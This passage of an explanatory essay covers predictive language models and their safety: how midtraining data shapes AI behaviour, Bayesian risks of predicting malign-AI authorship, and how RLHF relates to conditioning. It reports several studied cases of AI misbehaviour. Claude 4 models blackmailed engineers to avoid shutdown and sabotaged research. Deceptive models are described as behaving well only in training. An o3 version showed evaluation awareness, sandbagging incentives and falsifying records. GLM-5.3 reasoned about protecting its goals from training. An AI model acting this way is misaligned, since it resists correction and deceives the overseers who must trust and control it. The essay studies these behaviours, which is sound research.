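The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. The fall from 45% to 9% could partly reflect practice on similar scenarios, but the fall from 40% to 6% was on questions the researchers had written no documents for. Some of the difference remained after the models were later trained as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

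The documents about misaligned AIs had a weaker effect. They made no difference on the other questions, and after assistant training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Choosing between two described actions is also much easier than carrying out a plan, and these models were far less capable than the best ones.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found something similar in Anthropic's models: Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and acts as an AI would in such a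 story. In a related test on sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Training the model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, so the model had not simply learned the right answer to the test.

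Adding more text of this kind may not make requests for an AI's answer safe, because a small amount of later training can reverse its effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes by the rules of a charter, even when a cheaper ship is available. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the highest profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%.

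In conversation, both versions of this model endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking them about their priorities would not have revealed the change. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

More capable models may also fall back on worse expectations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's 2025 concern that the problem could become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because their training text appears to portray such systems much more negatively.

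### When the predictor infers an AI author

A prompt that never mentions an AI author can still lead the predictor to infer one. In an early example from Hubinger and colleagues, a GPT-3.5 model wrote a short article called "The future of AI". When asked who wrote it, the model answered "an AI writer". Fine-tuning may have biased the model towards this answer.

The base rate of AI authors has risen since then. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English web pages collected in July 2026. The detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them, and on more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

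The quality of the work is also evidence about its author. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly meant exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly meant a computer. As AI systems improve in other fields, excellent work in those fields will also be evidence of an AI author.

This matters most if the inferred author is a malign AI, meaning one that pursues its own goals at people's expense. Suppose a user asks for a paper, dated next year, that solves the problem of aligning powerful AI. People are very unlikely to write one by then, but an AI that wanted to manipulate its readers might well publish something that looked like one. If the predictor assigns a higher probability to the AI author, it will output its best guess at the manipulative paper.

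Bayes' rule gives the size of the danger. Let *m* be the probability the predictor assigns, before it sees the prompt, to a malign AI already existing in secret. Assume that this AI could fake any observation and would certainly fake the one in the prompt. Let *h* be the probability that people would produce the requested work if there were no such AI. Once the predictor conditions on the work existing, the probability that the malign AI is behind it is

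*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*h*).

With *m* at 0.1%, the formula gives the following results.

| How often people would produce the work | Chance of predicting the malign AI |
| --- | --- |
| 10% of the time | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

The two explanations are equally likely when *h* is about the same as *m*. Rarer work more probably comes from the AI, even though the predictor initially thought such an AI very unlikely.

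This can happen even if no malign AI exists or appears in the training data, as long as the predictor gives the possibility some weight. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Trusting that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though they have only human abilities.

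The assumption that the AI would certainly fake the observation is pessimistic. An AI with its own aims might have no interest in this particular user, or might not anticipate the request. If it would fake the work only 1 time in 100, the 91% in the last row falls to about 9%. But the 0.1% starting point could be too low. Hubinger and colleagues point out that uncertainty about what other AI companies are secretly doing could make the predictor's estimate quite high. The user knows neither number for certain, and the prediction depends on the predictor's estimates rather than the user's.

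### Why more evidence doesn't remove the AI

Adding observations can rule out an April Fools' joke, but not a malign AI that can fake any observation. If a user adds a news report that no powerful AI exists, the AI could have faked that too, so the AI explanation remains as probable as before. People, however, would now have to produce both the work and the report, which can lower *h* but cannot raise it. Each further observation therefore either raises the chance of predicting the AI or leaves it unchanged.

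That chance therefore has a minimum, which depends on *m*. An observation that people often produce and a malign AI could rarely fake would lower it, but it is hard to think of one that a superintelligent AI couldn't fake. A solution to ELK might let the user condition directly on there being no such AI, instead of on reports that there is none.

The possibility that the training data comes from a simulation creates a similar floor. Whoever ran the simulation could make anything appear in the data, so a surprising enough observation would make a simulation more likely too. Hubinger and colleagues doubt any prompt could fix this, and think the solution probably lies in how developers train and inspect the model.

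### Near-term requests and imagined disasters

Prompts can do more to avoid predictions of work by malign AIs that don't exist yet. A user could ask only about the near future, which leaves little time for anyone to build one. But this also leaves people little time to do the work themselves. If people have a 10% chance of finishing some research within ten years, they might have only a 0.01% chance of finishing it within a month, which brings the chance of predicting an existing malign AI back to 91%.

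The user can also describe a world in which AI progress has stalled, perhaps because a solar flare or a war has destroyed chip factories, and ask the model to predict what researchers there would write.

Suppose the user wants ten years of research, which people would complete 10% of the time if no malign AI interfered. The predictor gives a 0.1% chance that a malign AI already exists and a 20% chance that someone will build one during the ten years. If either AI would fake the research, there is about a 72% chance that the output predicts an AI's work rather than people's. The user then adds news reports, dated this year, of a disaster that prevents anyone from building a new AI for a decade. If the predictor gives such a disaster a 5% chance, the chance of predicting an AI's work falls to about 17%. All the remaining risk comes from the AI that may already exist, since it could have faked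 the news.

If the predictor assigned the disaster only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the figure would be about 91%, which is worse than with no disaster. The predictor must therefore assign the imagined event a reasonably high probability, and its estimate may differ from the user's. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a nuclear war that leaves some safety researchers alive and able to work. They acknowledge that a model with an advanced understanding of international politics might assign such a war an extremely low probability. When the model is predicting the future, users could first ask it for its estimate of the event's probability.

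The prompt could instead describe a world in which AI developers cooperate closely and use careful methods, so that any AI the predictor infers is more likely to be benign. The user would have to know which methods are safe, and someone who knew that could use them directly. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see this mainly as a backstop.

### Training only on the past

Developers could lower *m* itself by training a predictor only on old text. For example, a model with no data from after 2015 would probably assign very low odds to a malign superintelligence already existing.

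Some researchers already build models with strict cutoffs for other reasons. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, a family of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, built to test forecasts of events whose outcomes were not in the training data. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on English text from 1700 to 1913.

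They found it hard to enforce a cutoff. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and the researchers could not be sure of removing them all. An earlier model with a 1930 cutoff could name the US president of 1936. Fine-tuning can also introduce modern knowledge, because developers usually get their example answers from modern people or AI systems. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building answers almost entirely from words in the historical documents.

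The 1913 model answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for a modern model just over half its size. A cutoff just before ChatGPT's release would weaken a model much less, since the training data would still include most of the web and nearly all of modern science. But the disadvantage would grow every year, because the model would have no information about later discoveries.

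Developers could train on recent text as well and ask only about an altered past, such as a 2020 in which a nuclear war broke out. But the model would have plenty of evidence that no such war happened, so it might treat the prompt as fiction or as a sign that something had manipulated the record.

### Removing text written by AI

Developers could also keep recent data but remove everything written by AI. The model might then learn that its camera never records AI output, and continue to predict only human text even if AIs were common in the world.

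The first difficulty is finding the AI text. Detectors misclassify some documents, as Bestvater and colleagues acknowledge. Their detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which suggests a false alarm rate of around 1%. Missed pages matter more than false alarms. If 100,000 of a million pages are AI-written and a filter catches 99% of those, 1,000 remain. The rule "never predict AI text" would then no longer fit the data, so training would do little to favor that rule.

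AI-written text may also carry traits that a reader can't see. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave one model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the trait. This happens most consistently when both models derive from the same original, but it can also happen between different models if the training prompts are varied enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect may matter little in full-scale training. Otherwise, developers would need to know a text's source as well as its content.

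A malign AI could persuade people to write text that served its goals, and that text would pass even a perfect filter. Hubinger and colleagues call this perhaps the most serious objection to the method.

Tice and colleagues found that removing text *about* AI, a separate measure, helped less than adding documents about well-behaved AIs. Those documents address how an AI behaves when it is the author, but they don't make the predictor more likely to infer a human author. Because AI systems wrote them, they also add to the AI-written text that this remedy is meant to remove.

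### Splitting the work

Large requests are dangerous because people are unlikely to complete them, so several smaller requests may be safer. Suppose a project has four independent parts, each of which people would complete 10% of the time. They would complete all four 0.01% of the time, so if *m* is 0.1%, a model asked for the whole project has a 91% chance of predicting the malign AI. If the model is asked for each part separately, the chance is 1% per request, or about 4% that it predicts the AI at least once.

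This works only if each run starts afresh. If the user pastes the first part into the prompt for the second, and so on, the last prompt contains three improbable results. The predictor then has to account for those and the fourth together, which brings the chance back to 91%. Starting afresh rules out most methods in which a model builds on its own earlier answers, and much research needs such methods.

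The number of runs has a limit too. If each run independently has a probability *p* of predicting a malign AI, a user can expect the first such output after about 1/*p* runs, or 100 runs if *p* is 1%.

The limit doesn't apply if the runs succeed or fail together. Suppose the user is unsure whether malign AIs are common in the world they are asking about, but the predictor is certain. Then either every run predicts people or every run predicts an AI, so extra runs add no risk. Users could also compare answers and keep what most runs agree on, but this only helps if a malign output does no harm before they discard it.

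### Asking for no more than the model can do

Hubinger and colleagues also recommend never asking for better work than the model can produce. Suppose a model's best work is as good as what people would produce 1% of the time. If the user asks for work that people would produce only 0.01% of the time, the work won't improve, but the chance that the model is predicting a malign AI rises from about 9% to 91%.

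To find the right level, a user could prepare a list of increasingly ambitious requests, work down it while measuring the quality of the results, and stop when the results no longer improve. For mathematics, a proof checker could do the measuring. Measuring quality is harder for work that people can't judge, which is where they need this method most. They would have to estimate the model's limit from tasks they can check and hope that the limit is similar for tasks they can't.

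Users could also stay well below the limit and settle for work that competent people routinely produce. This is the safest option, but more capable models would then bring little extra benefit. Hubinger and colleagues see the other remedies as ways to widen the range of safe requests.

### Whether the method only works in a safe world

Hubinger and colleagues themselves worry that the method would work only where people were already going to be safe, and so would not reduce the overall risk. Predicting the future is fairly safe if malign AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but dangerous if they are likely to.

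Part of their answer is that a predictor can describe a success that is unlikely to happen. Suppose people have a 10% chance of solving a problem in time. If they carry on working, they will probably fail. But they could instead ask a capable predictor what the solution looks like in the cases where people succeed. With *m* at 0.1%, there is a 99% chance that it predicts human work. This advantage disappears if the predictor predicts that malign AIs are already common. With *m* at 50%, the same request has a 91% chance of predicting an AI.

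The predicted people also have an easier task than real people, because they only have to find the answer and write it down. Predicted researchers who survive a nuclear war may be unable to use what they discover, but readers in the actual world could.

This is a good reply for a limited period. It requires a predictor that can do the work but still assigns a low probability to a hidden malign AI, and the second condition becomes harder to meet as AI advances. Using the method could also shorten the period. Each time people take a strange action because of a predictor's output, the world looks a little more as if a hidden AI were influencing events. A later predictor trained on the record of those actions may then have a higher *m*.

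### The human ceiling

Even if every remedy works, the method can't safely produce anything that people could never have produced. For such work, *h* is zero and the formula gives 100%, because only an AI could have produced it. Hubinger and colleagues estimate that the limit is roughly what a group of very capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in about five years. They hope that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the world will fall below this limit, so that people can use them to work out how to align the next ones.

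Predicting human work has practical drawbacks even on tasks that humans can do. A person's way of breaking a hard problem into steps may not suit a model, because models and people find different steps easy. A model that predicts a human assistant will also claim to be human if a user asks. A second model could rewrite its replies to correct this, at some extra cost.

The usable range may end well below what people could achieve, because the prediction depends on who probably did the work as well as who could have. Specialists might have proved the Unique Games Conjecture eventually, but an OpenAI system proved it first, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. A predictor trained on that history and given the opening of another celebrated proof could reasonably assign a high probability to an AI author. The user could date the proof to 2015 to make a human author more likely, but people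 in 2015 almost never produced such proofs.

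## Whether today's language models still behave as predictors

Asking a model for the work a human would produce makes sense only if the model is predicting. Good training scores can't confirm this, because several very different systems would get the same scores.

### Systems that fit the same data

Hubinger and colleagues describe each candidate by the camera it tracks and how it gets from that camera to an output. They use "camera" broadly to include whatever an agent cares about, so a model with the goal of making paperclips would track the number of paperclips in the world.

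| Candidate | What it tracks | What it outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor with a fixed physical camera | One real process of data collection, such as what certain websites showed from 2015 to 2022 | The likeliest next observation |
| General inductor | Every process that could have produced its data, weighted by fit | A weighted mixture of what those processes would show next |
| Agent that maximises long-run accuracy | The prompts it will get over a long period, and their correct continuations | Whatever gives the best total score |
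| Deceptive model | Progress towards some other goal | Whatever serves that goal, which during training means accurate predictions |

All four output the same thing on an ordinary training document but differ elsewhere. For example, the agent that maximises long-run accuracy might give a poor forecast today if that led people to ask easier questions tomorrow, and a deceptive model might mislead its users once this served its goal. The training data therefore fit a safe system and several unsafe ones equally well, which is the same problem developers had with the two reporters in the SmartVault.

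Hubinger and colleagues set aside simpler accounts of language models, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb or a simulation of a single author. What people write depends on their surroundings. A reply to an email, for example, depends on the email, its sender and perhaps that morning's news, so a model that predicts replies well has to represent more than the person replying. The argument applies to models that match people across many tasks, and a weaker model could still be mostly rules of thumb.

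### Why prediction may be an easy goal to learn

The usual argument that training could produce a deceptive model starts from the complexity of what developers want. If they want a model to satisfy human preferences, even a model that understands the world very well would need a lot of extra information to specify that goal. A deceptive model could have a much simpler goal and work out, when needed, what behaviour its trainers would reward. If training favours simple solutions, it may favour the deceptive model.

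Deception could also develop gradually. A model might first learn a crude version of the intended goal, then come to understand its training before that goal became accurate. From then on it could score well by acting as if it had the intended goal, so training would do little to correct the goal it actually had.

Hubinger and colleagues think both arguments are much weaker for predictors. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in understanding the world, which a deceptive model also has to do. The remaining instruction, to output what comes next, is about as short as any goal could be. Replacing it with another goal would make a deceptive model little or no simpler, and a crude version of the prediction goal would soon become precise.

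Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, also does little to reward planning. It scores each prediction separately, so an answer gets no extra credit for helping later. A model can use the fact that it is in training to improve its predictions only slightly, for instance on text about AI companies. These protections are incomplete, because a model that predicts people must represent how they pursue long-term goals. Later training could cause the model to use the same representations to choose its own outputs.

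### How the camera generalises

One weakness of the simplicity argument is that "output what comes next" is incomplete until something specifies what the next observation would be. If a model is trained on web pages collected up to 2022, its training data include no pages from 2030 and no examples from a world in which people stopped collecting pages. The data don't determine what the next observation would be in those cases, so the model must contain some rule that does.

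The simplest rule may be to consider every data source that could have produced the training text, as a general inductor does. Restricting those sources to real, physical processes takes additional information. A deceptive model doesn't need such a rule, because it can compute which continuation would serve its goal in each case. But it does need a way to evaluate how well any situation serves that goal, which also takes information.

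A small difference in complexity could greatly affect whether training produces a predictor or a deceptive model. Suppose each extra bit of information a candidate needs halves its chances, and that the prediction goal and the deceptive model's goal take 100 bits each. The two are then equally likely. If the predictor needs 20 more bits to specify a physical camera, the deceptive model becomes about a million times as likely. Real training doesn't favor simplicity this strictly, and nobody knows the true numbers. The example shows only that a simple goal isn't enough to favor the predictor if the camera is complicated to specify.

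Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting training data as simply as possible, so that the intended camera is easy to specify. They don't expect theory to show which camera a model has learned, and think people will have to examine the model's internals to find out.

### Data from a simulation

A general inductor brings its own problem, even though it has no goal besides prediction. Its data could have come from a computer simulation, whose operators can show it anything. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a future malign AI might run many such simulations to influence what the inductor predicts. If the inductor gave these simulations enough weight, it would predict whatever their operators were likely to show next, even if no such AI existed yet.

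An unusual prompt makes this worse. Suppose the inductor gives simulated sources a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a prompt reports an event that would appear in 1 in 10 simulations but only 1 in 100,000 times in reality. The simulated sources then contribute 0.0001 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000, to the probability of the report. The real sources contribute almost the same amount, so the inductor now gives a simulation about a 50% chance.

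As with a hidden malign AI, adding observations to the prompt can't rule out a simulation. Dating the prompt to 2015 makes a powerful AI inside the described world less likely, but it doesn't help against simulations, because anyone with enough computing power could simulate 2015 at any later time. Users can only keep their requests ordinary, and even then the inductor's initial estimate of how likely a simulation is remains.

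A predictor with a fixed physical camera would avoid the problem, because it would predict what the real cameras record, not what a simulated camera would record. Training might produce such a predictor, since considering simulations does not improve accuracy on ordinary text. But a model that had learned a very general search for explanations would consider simulations automatically. A model might also consider simulations and refuse to let them influence its predictions, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. Such a system would be more like an agent than a predictor.

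This is the most speculative worry about predictors. It arises only if a model searches extremely widely for explanations of its data, and ordinary use of a language model gives no indication of whether it does.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model before people use it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, they train a reward model to predict which of two texts people will prefer, then train the language model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly.

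Hubinger and colleagues use the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that a model fine-tuned with RLHF is still a predictor. On this view, fine-tuning works like a very long prompt, shifting the model from predicting text in general to predicting the sort of text that people rate highly. The precautions for prompting a predictor would continue to apply, though users would still have to ask who writes such text.

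Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the main theoretical reason to take the hypothesis seriously. They point out that if training rewarded a model for high scores and nothing else, the best model would output the single highest-scoring text every time. Developers commonly prevent this by penalising the model for moving away from its pretrained version. Let π₀(*x*) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a text *x*, π(*x*) the probability after fine-tuning, and *r*(*x*) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

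average *r*(*x*) − β × KL(π, π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) over texts drawn from the fine-tuned model. The number β sets the price of moving. The probabilities that maximise this objective are

π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes them add up to 1.

The proof rearranges the objective into β log *Z* − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π\* are identical. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through, so the result is not limited to single replies.

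The formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The pretrained probability is the prior, and exp(*r*(*x*)/β) plays the part of the evidence.

Suppose a question has only two possible replies, a direct answer that the pretrained model gives 20% of the time and an evasive one that it gives 80% of the time. The direct answer gets a reward of 1 and the evasive one gets 0. With β = 0.5, the direct answer's weight is 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, and the evasive answer's weight stays at 0.8. The direct answer's new probability is 1.48/2.28, or about 65%.

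At this setting, leaving the model unchanged scores 0.20 on the objective. Always giving the direct answer earns the full reward of 1 but also a penalty of about 0.80, so it also scores about 0.20. The 65% mixture scores 0.41. Other values of β give different mixtures.

| β | Probability of the direct answer at the optimum |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

In one case, the optimum is exactly what a predictor would output given a condition. Suppose β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader would accept the reply. If that probability is 90% for the direct answer and 30% for the evasive one, the weights are 0.2 × 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.3, which gives the direct answer a probability of 43%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for the probability that a reply was direct, given that the reader accepted it. Hubinger and colleagues recommend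 rewards of this form because such rewards make it clearer what the model has been conditioned on.

### What the optimum leaves open

The formula describes the optimal probabilities, which training may not reach. Fine-tuned models often show mode collapse, settling on a narrow range of outputs even when others would score equally well. At the optimum, those other outputs would remain in proportion to their pretrained probabilities. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during training. Some developers limit drift by stopping training early instead of using an explicit penalty. The proof doesn't cover this method, although Hubinger and colleagues suspect that it makes little practical difference.

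A more serious gap is that, even if training worked perfectly, the formula would fix only the probabilities of a network's outputs on the training prompts. It would not limit how the network computes them or what it does with prompts unlike those in training. A deceptive model that understood its training could match the optimum exactly by giving the direct answer 65% of the time.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways fine-tuning might turn a predictor into an agent. In one, the model starts out predicting a helpful person, which requires it to represent how that person pursues goals, along with much else about them and their surroundings. Fine-tuning for helpfulness no longer tests most of that other knowledge, so training could remove it and let the goal-pursuing part choose the outputs directly. Mixing ordinary prediction into the fine-tuning should make this less likely, because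 the model would still need the other knowledge.

The other route again depends on simplicity. A prompt supplies the model's condition as input, whereas fine-tuning has to store it in the network's parameters. Fully describing the right sort of helpful assistant could take a lot of information, and an agent with a short goal that works out for itself what will earn reward might take less.

Even if fine-tuning always selects a condition, developers may not get the one they intended. A model rewarded for predicting photographs that people find beautiful might learn to predict photographs from a more beautiful world, or from a photographer trying to please the people judging them. Training for helpfulness is likewise consistent with both "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

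### Assistants as predicted characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic develop the conditioning hypothesis into a broader account of AI assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to predict many kinds of character, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the network is generating.

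The account explains some otherwise odd results. Training a model to insert security flaws into code can lead it to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. A character who sabotages code without being asked is probably malicious in general, so the training examples are evidence that the model should predict a malicious character in other conversations too. The effect goes away when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because a character who writes it on request need not be malicious.

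Models' internal activations also suggest that they still behave as predictors. When researchers inject activation patterns that accompany sarcasm or secrecy in human characters, the Assistant shows the same traits. Fine-tuning creates some patterns that the pretrained model lacked, but in one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these were under 1% of the total.

Outside a chat format, fine-tuned models often still behave like predictors. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the bare line "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued with the closing brackets and settings of a programming notebook instead of a poem, as though the line had come from inside such a file. Consistent with this, Casademunt and colleagues found that censored Chinese models became more truthful when they removed the chat formatting.

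Another of their experiments counts against the idea that a fine-tuned model only predicts. In the prompt, a user says that the model will get a harmless problem about dice if a coin lands heads, and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The prompt stops just before the result. The tasks don't affect how the coin lands, so a predictor should give both results about the same chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to a task it preferred, while its pretrained version stayed close to 50%.

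The missing word was the user's, so the Assistant's preferences had affected a prediction of someone else's words. This is a problem for anyone who asks a fine-tuned model to predict human work, because a paper that the model attributes to a human researcher may partly reflect what the Assistant would prefer the researcher to write. A preference for harmless tasks does little damage, but other preferences might do more.

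Marks and colleagues conclude that the view of fine-tuning as only conditioning is somewhat too strong, but they are unsure what should replace it. The possibilities range from a network with no goals, where the Assistant's traits merely carry over into its other predictions, to a network that has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

They also describe an intermediate possibility directly relevant to eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, a model can predict two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob on that subject and as Alice on every other. The system would then withhold information it represents, even though neither character lies.

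### Agents trained on long tasks

The persona account may become less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning, because long training gives a model more opportunity to learn behaviour that doesn't come from any character it predicts. Marks and colleagues expect this in principle, but they didn't notice their account getting worse at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when developers substantially increased such training.

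Some of the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how people score or supervise it, when the task doesn't raise the subject. The researchers tracked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though its training included no such tests.

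The increase in the model's references to being evaluated depended on incentives. In one test, the model learned that developers would not deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold, which gave it a possible reason to do badly on purpose. The references became much more common over training, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

Safety training reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs on a programming task that was impossible to complete. On a task that tempted the model to falsify records, it reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's researchers can't yet tell whether the model's reasons had improved or it had stopped writing them down. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

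These results don't refute the conditioning hypothesis. Going from 2% to 20.6% multiplies the odds of a behaviour by about 13, and in Korbak and colleagues' formula a reward advantage of 2.5 × β would produce that increase without creating anything new. But the formula applies to situations that training rewarded, and training did not reward the situations in these tests. The researchers also found no sign that the model had taken on a villainous character, which is the persona account's explanation for why models turn malicious after training on insecure code.

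Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI evaluator Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, occasionally considers how its actions will affect its own training. For example, it might reason that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and so become more likely later. Højmark and Newman had not tried to provoke this reasoning, which appeared in tasks that never mentioned training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained an earlier model in the series to learn from long interactions as an agent. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company scaled up its fine-tuning for GLM-5.3 with more, and more varied, simulated workspaces.

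A deceptive model that behaves well in training to keep its goals would need this ability. In the cases Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers shared. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

A defender of the conditioning hypothesis could reply that the pretraining text contains many discussions of AI systems that resist training, so a predicted AI character might well reason this way. That is possible, but the output would still depend partly on its expected effect on later training, whether the reasoning belongs to the network or to a character. A user who wants to know what a human expert would write needs an output that does not depend on that effect.

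None of this shows that today's agents have a lasting hidden goal. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, and that the goals stated in its instructions significantly influenced whether it deceived. Behaviour that changes with the instructions fits a model acting on its current task better than one pursuing the same secret aim everywhere. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who also worked on the metagaming study, discusses current models in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He thinks they mostly seek reward or a grader's approval, but warns that a model with a real long-term goal could in principle behave identically.

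Measuring training better may help when a model's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is still acting as a predictor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for quantifying which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. If developers could show that training had directly rewarded a habit, they would have less reason to attribute it to a character from the pretraining text.

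### Where the assumption fits

The predictor assumption is most plausible for weather models. A model that forecasts wind and pressure learns from physical measurements, so the process that turns events in the world into its training data is comparatively simple. Those data contain no discussion of AI, graders or training, and the model does not need a representation of itself to make forecasts. Deception would require goals and an understanding of people, which a model is unlikely to learn from weather station measurements.

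Base models, which are pretrained language models without fine-tuning, come next. They are trained only to predict, and the one in the coin test showed no general preference between the tasks. But people know much less about how a base model's camera generalises than about how a weather model's does, and the text base models are trained on includes plenty about AI systems and how developers test them.

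Whether a dedicated forecaster still behaves as a predictor depends on how developers build it. If they fine-tune a base model on questions with known outcomes and score each forecast separately with a proper scoring rule, the training goal stays close to pure prediction. Scoring a long series of forecasts as a whole is riskier, because it could reward an agent for making later questions easier. A chat assistant prompted to forecast keeps whatever habits its training gave it.

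Chat assistants only partly fit the assumption that language models behave as predictors, since they seem to combine a predicted character with preferences that spread beyond it. Agents that have had long reinforcement learning fit it worst. People who use such agents should rely on checks of the output, such as proofs and tests, because they can't assume that a prompt determines whose work the model is predicting.

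A base model is therefore the better choice for predicting human work, if its developer makes one available, but it is harder to use. When Hubinger and colleagues tried some of their prompts on davinci, an early OpenAI base model, it tended to repeat itself or recite memorised text, while a fine-tuned version from the same period wrote coherent essays.

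## Predictions that change what they predict

A model that only predicts can still influence events, even if nobody intends it to, because people read its predictions and act on them. If a newspaper prints a forecast that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecast of a severe epidemic may persuade a government to act in time to prevent it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for cases like these, in which making a prediction can change reality.

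Predictions that change what they predict weaken one of the main reasons for using a predictor, which is that it reports what will happen without trying to bring anything about. Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if people read them. Accuracy then doesn't determine which one the predictor gives, but the one it gives affects what happens.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

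Let *p* be the published probability of an event and *f*(*p*) the event's actual probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which means it is still correct after publication.

Suppose publishing a forecast of *p* makes the real chance of the event *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A forecast of 90% is then too high, because publishing it makes the real chance 74%, and a forecast of 10% is too low, because the real chance becomes 26%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, since publishing it makes the real chance 50%.

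Social scientists argued for decades about whether such forecasts exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that self-consistent forecasts exist. For a single probability, one exists whenever *f* has no jumps. Since *f*(0) can't be below 0 and *f*(1) can't be above 1, the graph of *f* must meet the line *f*(*p*) = *p* somewhere.

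If *f* does jump, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. In the simplified version, the outbreak happens if and only if there is no distancing. Every forecast above 50% therefore makes the real chance zero, and every other forecast makes it 100%.

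Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if *f* jumps. But these forecasts can be useless. In the outbreak example, a forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 49% or 51%. The forecasts would average 50% and outbreaks would happen half the time, but an outbreak would follow every 49% forecast and no 51% forecast. Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecaster can have the highest expected error of all the alternatives, as happens with the 50% forecast in the first example.

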